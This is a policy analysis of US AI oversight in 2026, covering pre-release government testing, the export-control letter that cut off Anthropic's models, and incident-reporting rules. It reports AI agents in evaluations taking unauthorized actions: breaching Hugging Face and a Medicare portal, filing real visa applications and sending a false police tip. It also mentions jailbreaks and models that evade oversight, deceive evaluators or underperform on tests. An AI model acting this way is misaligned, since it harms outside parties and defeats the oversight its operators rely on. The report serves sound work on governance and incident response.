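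Tests are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose evaluators try 1,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and never succeed. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of working, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). They therefore can't rule out a 0.3% success rate, and at that rate a million attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 successes. Attackers also try things that no evaluator thought of.

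Written reports can cover plans and security measures that a test doesn't show, and can help testers decide where to look. Testing can also lead to requests for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies that offer models for review may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results." BIS had wanted to ask about some of the same things.

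Private evaluators can do some of this work, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors. But a company can limit what private evaluators see or stop using them. It can do the same to CAISI, though that would hurt the company more politically.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

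- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose the partners that get early access.

The order counts the government's 30 days of access back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before its public release. News reports usually describe the period as the 30 days before public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

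As the order is worded, only hacking ability makes a model "covered." A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, which extend to biological and chemical risks.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This restricts only what officials can base on that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 60 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

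### The letter to Anthropic

In early June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model for cybersecurity, Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Before the launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

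At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required the company "until further notice" to have a license to give any "foreign person" anywhere access to a Mythos or Fable model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its customers' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

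The letter did not explain the danger. A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. Anthropic believed the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence.

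The legal basis was also new. Commerce relied partly on a rule covering exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. Mayer Brown points out that the rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied worldwide. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review.

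In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026). The exemption covered the listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5, the version most customers had been using.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That description is so vague that another developer would find it hard to prepare for the same test.

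### OpenAI's staged release

Anthropic's models were still restricted when OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 organizations.

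Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer," according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI said it sent names and the government gave feedback, which could mean a veto or a suggestion.

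Sol, the most powerful version, had not reached the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's standard. In tests on the browser engines behind Chrome and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI still called the preview the best route to a wide release, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems. The public release followed on July 9.

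### Is cooperation voluntary?

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who proposed regulating companies by size, called it an "informal" one.

The letter to Anthropic only partly fits this description, because Anthropic had not refused anything and had let officials test Fable before the launch. A developer that wanted only to avoid such a letter might conclude that giving officials early access offers no protection. But competitors could also see that Anthropic got its models back by cooperating further, without going to court.

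Cooperation also began long before the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements in 2024, before anyone had used export controls in this way. Developers benefit from the tests, partly because they get help from experts with access to classified information. The three agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory reviews. The timing looks like pressure, but negotiations with three companies had presumably taken longer than a day.

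The testing itself therefore seems voluntary. A request to delay a release or restrict its customers is different after June 12, because both sides know what Commerce can do within 90 minutes. OpenAI received its request while a rival's flagship product was offline. That doesn't prove OpenAI agreed out of fear of a similar letter, since a two-week preview was a fairly small concession. TechTarget notes that a company that sells to federal agencies has a further reason to agree.

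The threat is limited because a court can review an export-control order. The controls also concern foreigners, so a company that could identify its American users could keep serving them. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship, according to a separate article on Mondaq. A second letter might then cut off only its foreign customers. Such a letter would do the company less damage and might be easier for officials to send.

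### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 they went through it with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework and had not done so by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

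Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During a review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. The officials wanted model versions as close to release as possible.

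Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. For example, if a company trained a model from June 1 to July 5 and planned to give it to trusted partners on September 1, the government could start testing on August 2, 30 days before that release and four weeks after training ended. Under the BIS rule, the company would have reported the training run by April 15, 109 days earlier. If the company kept the model for its own staff, the 30-day period would never begin.

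The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, saying it was "never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models. He has a point, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer, and US officials can download its model once it is released. But this reasoning doesn't apply to American open-weight developers. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for their models than for closed models, which a company can switch off. Officials told industry executives they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

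### The arguments over secrecy

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities before release. But she objects that it did so for two months without published criteria, defined timelines or any legal basis beyond pressure. Her claim about legal basis is accurate for GPT-5.6, where officials only made a request, but too strong for Anthropic's case, because the June 12 letter cited a statute and a regulation, though their use was doubtful.

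She wants officials to explain what makes a model covered, who chooses the organizations with early access (about 100 by her count), how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She also wants a fixed time limit for each review. If the limit passed, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

Some of this has to stay secret, or developers could prepare for the tests and foreign governments could learn what the NSA can detect. De Mooy agrees that the test methods can stay classified. She points to older export rules, under which the government published the encryption key length that required a license but kept its assessment methods secret.

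An exact threshold would be harder to publish for hacking ability than for key length, because a developer might make its model underperform on the test. Officials would have little reason to object, however, if the developer stayed under the threshold by actually making the model worse at hacking. Neither possibility is relevant to whether the government publishes a deadline or a right of appeal.

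The need for speed better justifies writing the framework without public comment than keeping it unpublished. Officials completed it in 60 days, far less time than BIS took just to propose its rule. Months of public comment would have left them without agreed procedures for the next powerful model. But publishing the finished document would take little time. The White House has not explained why it won't publish it, and national security may be only part of the reason.

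Secrecy also affects competition. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that it favors the largest developers, who have seen it, over the smaller and open-source companies that were mostly absent from the briefings. Companies outside the framework may face fewer obligations for now, but a start-up about to catch up with the leaders cannot know when a review would apply or how long to allow for it.

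### Officials' discretion in 2024 and 2026

The Trump administration had called Biden's reporting requirement overly burdensome. The table compares the BIS proposal with what the administration used in 2026.

| | BIS proposal | Framework under Order 14409 | Letter of June 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Developers' consent | Export control law |
| Who is affected | US persons above published compute thresholds | Developers of models that the NSA director designates | One company |
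| What officials receive | Written answers, starting before training | The model, shortly before release | No information |
| Notice | 30 days to answer questions | Up to 30 days of access | About 90 minutes |
| Effect on the model | None | None without the developer's agreement | Offline for all customers |

Under the rule proposed in 2024, BIS would have had wide discretion over its questions, but a developer could have read the rule, calculated whether it was covered, and known that no answer would by itself stop a release. In 2026, officials decided which models to hold back, which customers could have them, and for how long, under criteria that outsiders could not check. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for 18 days, whereas an unfair questionnaire would have taken up some weeks of a company's staff time.

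The BIS rule would probably not have prevented the June letter. BIS already had its export powers in 2024, and a company's answers about failed safeguards might have given BIS grounds to use them. A quarterly report would not have included the jailbreak, which apparently came to light after the release and reached officials through another company. IAPS suggested that BIS accept voluntary reports from third parties, which would have provided a channel for such information. Ideally, the developer would be able to respond before the government acted.

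Reporting would have helped more with planning. If officials had known in April which large models were coming that summer, they could have reserved testers and agreed on how long each review would last. De Mooy recommends a similar combination of a public compute or capability threshold, which developers could check before training ended, followed by classified tests of the model.

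## Incident reporting after the breaches of summer 2026

A government test shortly before release cannot catch a model that causes trouble while its developer is still training or evaluating it. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents did something unauthorized during training or evaluation. Agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks on their own. The count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, whose own tally of company reports and other documented cases is above 80. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the company.

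Enough is known about a few of these cases to check whether the existing reporting duties covered them.

### Four incidents and their dates

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which reviewed the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

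In June an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. TechRadar reported that OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days later, on September 10.

Two of Anthropic's incidents were stranger and did less damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

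| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When a government heard from the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | EU notified, date unclear |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | About June 18 | Unclear | September 10 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | October 8 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | About September 28 | Early October |

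Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and perhaps another week or so to tell the police, who criticized the company for both delays. Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would therefore have shortened the total delay only from roughly 80 days to 75, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months.

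Other discoveries were also slow. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. On July 30 Anthropic said that systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies undetected earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). The announcement came just over a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, which would be a good argument for sharing such news quickly.

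Outsiders still lack some of the dates. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress ask whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a firm involved in the evaluations, saw anomalous activity before July 23. They also ask whether anyone collected the network logs and whose job it was to review them. They had asked about this on August 10, and they write that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. Anthropic has no legal duty to answer a letter like this.

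### What the existing duties caught

According to GovAI, a think tank, as of mid-September the public had learned of the incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. This is weak evidence that nobody filed a mandatory report, because California keeps such reports confidential. But California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold.

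Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nothing suggests that the attack did. The Medicare breach and the visa applications would not have counted either. Nor would the false tip, although a report of a homicide can send armed officers to an innocent person's door. New York's law has nearly the same definitions, so it probably excludes the same cases.

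The European rules did better in the one case where the outcome is known, because OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches ran from July 20, the first report was due on July 25. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for reporting late.

This is encouraging, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI gave away little by telling officials. The harder case for a reporting duty is an incident that only the developer knows about. The visa applications were closer to that, and they probably would not have counted as serious under the Code, because they caused no damage.

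### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on incident reporting on September 18, before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its author, Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to the rules in US states and the EU:

1. Make companies report near misses. Officials could then learn of failures that caused no injury.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. All four incidents in the table happened before or outside normal commercial use, where rules written for released products may not apply.
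3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. The reviews of the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited, and GovAI says they left important questions unanswered. EU rules do not require an outside investigation either.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew it was under attack several days before OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents.
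5. Specify which data developers must preserve. If a company has deleted its network logs, investigators may never learn when the trouble started.
6. Try out safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry. The EU does not require developers to share them routinely.

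The scope of the recommendation on near misses depends heavily on the harm they are measured against. For Hugging Face's own security staff, the attack was a real breach. It was a near miss only in comparison with the deaths and injuries that California's law addresses. If lawmakers defined a near miss as an event that did no harm and left the threshold for incidents unchanged, the attack might count as neither.

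*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids that gap by defining an incident as any event that caused real-world harm or could have. It also notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. The drawback of the paper's broad definition is the number of events it covers, because agents make many small mistakes that could in principle have hurt someone.

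Independent investigations would also be hard to staff. They require people who can read through thousands of pages of an agent's actions, and few of those people are independent of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with METR, but if every developer did so after every incident, METR would soon have little time for other work. GovAI limits the requirement to sufficiently serious cases, which would help.

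Data preservation looks like the easiest recommendation to adopt. It requires only storage and some care with personal data. With preserved logs, officials who are unsure in July whether an event matters can still investigate it in October.

### Control incidents and near misses in the federal guidance

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. CAISSI (the Commerce Department testing center formerly called CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published the guidance on October 16. It uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

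It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which at least one agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures." These are the measures an operator uses to limit the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. The definition covers agents in development, under evaluation or in use, even if the incident affects nobody outside the company.

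An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys instructions that a hacker hid on a web page, the event does not count as a control incident, because the hacker's instructions are the primary cause.

A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so." For example, a filter might stop an agent's attempt to send a message to an outside company. If the filter had been off, the attempt could have been an incident.

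All four cases in the table appear to meet the definition of a control incident. The visa applications and the false tip closely match one of the guidance's examples, an agent that communicates with outside parties without authorization. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were also cybersecurity incidents. The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target of the harm, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source.

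This definition is far broader than California's, but the word "significant" leaves room for disagreement. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a common scoring system as future work. Until there is one, if one company reports 40 incidents and another reports four, the first may have more trouble with its agents or may just count more carefully.

The Mitiga executive also objects to leaving out actions caused by a hidden instruction or a tampered model. He argues that this creates a blind spot, because the victim suffers the same damage whoever caused it. His other objection is that the guidance addresses the companies that train and test agents, and its monitoring advice doesn't cover the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on someone else's system. He wants potential victims to keep their own logs where an agent can't reach them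 and to check the agent's report of its actions.

His first objection matters less for research than for reporting. Researchers studying why agents exceed their instructions need to separate those cases from ordinary hacking, but officials need reports of both to warn potential victims. They could collect both as long as each report included the apparent cause.

The ten practices range from preparation to reporting. After an incident, a developer should preserve the relevant model weights, logs and records of blocked actions so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. Before restarting the agent, it should verify its containment, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. It should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including the owners of systems the agent used only to reach another target.

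National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes two layers of reporting to the government. Companies should first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cyberattacks to CISA. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why. Kara had recommended similar reporting a month earlier, but as a requirement.

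### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which advises the president on AI policy. It first tried to impose a duty on developers less than a week after it was formed.

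Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8. The next day the task force declared that AI companies had to disclose and remedy such incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the move as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

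The statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties. It also lacked a legal basis, because a White House task force cannot create a duty for private companies by announcing one. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was in force on October 9 and could probably have supported a demand for reports about agents that reach government systems, but BIS would still have had to issue a survey or a rule.

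Clayton was less firm eight days later. According to MeriTalk, he said in an interview on October 17 that the visa applications were a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, so reporting was not yet an obligation. The difference may be small in practice for the largest developers, because after the export-control letter of June 12, few of them would want to risk the task force's response if they stayed silent.

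At its first formal meeting on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs and a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The process is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Jailbreaks usually come from people trying to misuse a model, so Michael's process would cover events that the October guidance leaves out.

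The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. Stan writes that the period began when the task force adopted its charter at that meeting, which would make the recommendations due around February 12, 2027. If the period began with the October 4 announcement, they would be due on February 1. The task force also agreed to commission a separate report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability." It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

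CISA, which helped write the October guidance, is not on the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). That may matter when an AI agent attacks a hospital or a power company, since CISA already works with those organizations. If Michael's office receives a developer's report of such an attack, someone will have to pass it on quickly.

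The task force met again on November 12. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNA also reports that companies had often disclosed their incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

Australia, whose Medicare portal was among the targets, moved toward reform in the same weeks, and its government accepted 18 recommendations on November 10. Acceptance does not by itself bind developers, so the effect will depend on the rules that follow. An obvious test for incident reporting is whether those rules would require a foreign company whose agent enters an Australian system to tell the government within days instead of 84 days later.

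### Candor and liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A more candid report is therefore more useful for prevention, but it also increases the company's legal risk.

The US government wants both to police AI companies and to have them speak candidly with it. In his October interview, Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat," and also called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. Andrew Ferguson, another leader of the task force, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has been preparing for possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5 to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement and develop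 guidance on prosecutions. That task force will be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company that sends a report to one group of officials therefore has reason to expect others to read it.

The October guidance does not discuss legal privilege, which keeps some communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. The National Law Review's article on the guidance already advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve that protection. The advice is sensible for companies, but officials could then find the frankest account of an incident the hardest to get.

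A simple calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and penalties if outsiders learned of it, and there is a 20% chance that they will learn of it even if the company keeps quiet. If a report would lead to the full cost, the company compares:

- silence: 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million on average;
- reporting: $50 million.

A company would pay a fine for concealment only if the incident came out. For silence to cost more than reporting on average, 0.2 × ($50 million + fine) has to exceed $50 million, so the fine must be above $200 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would raise the average cost of silence only to $10.2 million.

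A safe harbor lowers the expected cost of reporting. If the law keeps the report confidential and out of court, the company still faces the same 20% chance that outsiders will learn of the incident some other way. Reporting then costs $10 million on average and silence $10.2 million, so even California's small fine is enough to make reporting cheaper. These numbers are invented and leave out reputation, conscience and employees who might talk, but they show why a legislature that wants candid reports needs either very large fines or some protection for the reports. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could exceed $200 million for the largest developers, so Europe depends less on safe harbors.

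Kolt and colleagues included such protection in the mandatory version of their scheme. US aviation already has this kind of protection. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before others see the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

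NASA's aviation incident reporting system succeeds partly because NASA cannot punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design questions. CAISI, which tests models and has no regulatory powers, could run a similar system for AI. However, removing names from reports would offer less protection in AI because there are so few developers.

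The main argument against safe harbors is that they may disadvantage third parties that did not choose to take part in an evaluation, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia. If a breached company cannot use the developer's report in court, it may struggle to prove that the developer was careless. A generous safe harbor could also make developers less careful, since they could escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it promptly.

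A narrower safe harbor would address much of this. The law could protect the report but leave the underlying facts open to investigation, so a victim could still use its own logs and question the engineers. It could protect only companies that report within a fixed time after discovery and notify the victims, and it could exclude reckless conduct. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which seems right because nobody yet knows how many more incidents companies would report under them.

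The companies' behavior in 2026 is some evidence that they don't need protections to report incidents. Anthropic went to the State Department on its own initiative, and four developers disclosed embarrassing incidents without any protection. But outsiders can count only the incidents that became known, and some of those became known because someone other than the developer found them first.

In November the administration began to offer liability relief, though accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA similarly reports that officials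 discussed encouraging critical infrastructure providers to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

Relief for victims alone could encourage a bank to report that an agent had broken in, but it would not cover the agent's developer, and developers hold most of the information about why agents misbehave. In either version, the task force can ask federal agencies to refrain from enforcement but cannot stop a private lawsuit or action by a state attorney general.

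The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection for some of the monitoring and sharing they do to defend their networks, was also due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Without the act, a company that received an attack warning might hesitate to share it.

### What quarterly BIS questions would have surfaced

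The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would not have required incident reports, but it would have allowed BIS to ask about safety and reliability. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had notified BIS of large training runs, and every questionnaire had asked whether any model had acted outside its authorized environment. If BIS had sent its questions on July 25 and October 25, ten days after the quarterly notices, the answers would have been due on August 24 and November 24.

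OpenAI would have had to include the Hugging Face breach in its August answer, more than five weeks after the attack became public. If the company knew about the Medicare breach by then, it would have had to include that too, and a government would have learned of it 17 days before September 10. Otherwise, the company could have waited until November to report it. Anthropic did not notice the false police tip until late September, so its report on the tip would have been due on November 24, about seven weeks after the police were actually notified. The August visa applications would probably have been reported on the same schedule. In most of these cases, quarterly reporting would have been slower than the voluntary disclosures.

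BIS could have used its questions better by asking about weaknesses before anything went wrong. In April it might have asked each developer whether its test environments could reach the internet, whether anyone kept network logs and who reviewed them. Members of Congress asked Anthropic nearly the same questions in a letter. A company could ignore that letter, but it would have had to answer BIS within 30 days.

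The Hugging Face disclosure on July 16 would also have given BIS a reason to change the July questionnaire, if BIS had not already sent it. BIS could have asked every developer to search its records since January for similar events. An honest search would have had a good chance of finding the Medicare breach and the first visa application by August 24, and might have found the false police tip 35 days before Anthropic noticed it.

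That would have required open-ended questions, since nobody drafting a fixed form in 2024 was likely to ask about agents filling out government forms. BIS officials would also have had to see the significance of the Hugging Face attack within about a week. Under section 705's confidentiality rule, BIS would then have needed legal permission to tell Services Australia or anyone else outside the US government what it had found.

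## Proposals for a federal reporting law

In the summer of 2026, House members introduced two bills that would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. All three proposals would send reports to the Commerce Department, but they differ in how much more information officials could request and in what would happen to the state laws.

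### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the shorter bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25. It would require the Secretary of Commerce, within 180 days, to decide whom the law covers by setting "capability or other thresholds" and designating the developers and models that meet them. Officials could therefore include a small but capable model such as o1-mini. A developer could not tell from the act alone whether it had to report.

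A designated developer would have seven days to report after it knows or reasonably believes that one of these things has happened:

- a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or get into systems without permission;
- someone steals the model weights or makes a credible attempt to;
- a model shows abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
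- a model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research.

These events include discoveries as well as accidents. Anthropic would have had to tell Commerce about Mythos's hacking ability within a week of finding it, even though nobody had misused the model.

The act also covers near misses, but only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. A developer would have to report an intrusion if the intruder could have caused serious harm but happened not to want to. If the developer's filter stopped an agent's attack, that would not be a near miss, although the attempt itself might be reportable. The federal guidance of October 2026 would count both as near misses. The act's narrower definition would mean fewer reports, but officials would learn less about how often a single filter prevents an incident.

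Under the act, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 27, a week after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It might have qualified for an exemption, which covers behavior that appears only because an evaluation was designed to produce it. The exemption applies if the model is not in production and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation meant to produce hacking, but not the hacking of a real company.

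The secretary could add new kinds of reportable events by rule and could require reports to include any other information he finds appropriate. He could also subpoena records to check compliance. But the act does not require periodic reports, so officials could not routinely question a developer that has had no reportable events.

The act includes something close to a narrow safe harbor. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate that developer. A victim could still sue with information from another source, and agencies could use a report to respond to a national security risk. Officials could have defended the June 12 letter to Anthropic under the national security exception, so developers might not find the protection very reassuring.

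The maximum penalty under this act is $2 million for each day of a violation. In the earlier hypothetical example, where an incident would cost a company $50 million, a fine had to exceed $200 million for failing to report the incident to cost more than reporting it. The maximum penalty would reach $200 million after 100 days.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader draft on June 4. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and required independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It would also have required companies to report when AI was a "substantial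 factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

The draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

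Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- Any developer that has started training a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new model it releases and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with Commerce and send summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
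- A very large developer must also hire an organization licensed by Commerce to assess its safety practices at least every six months. The limits here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

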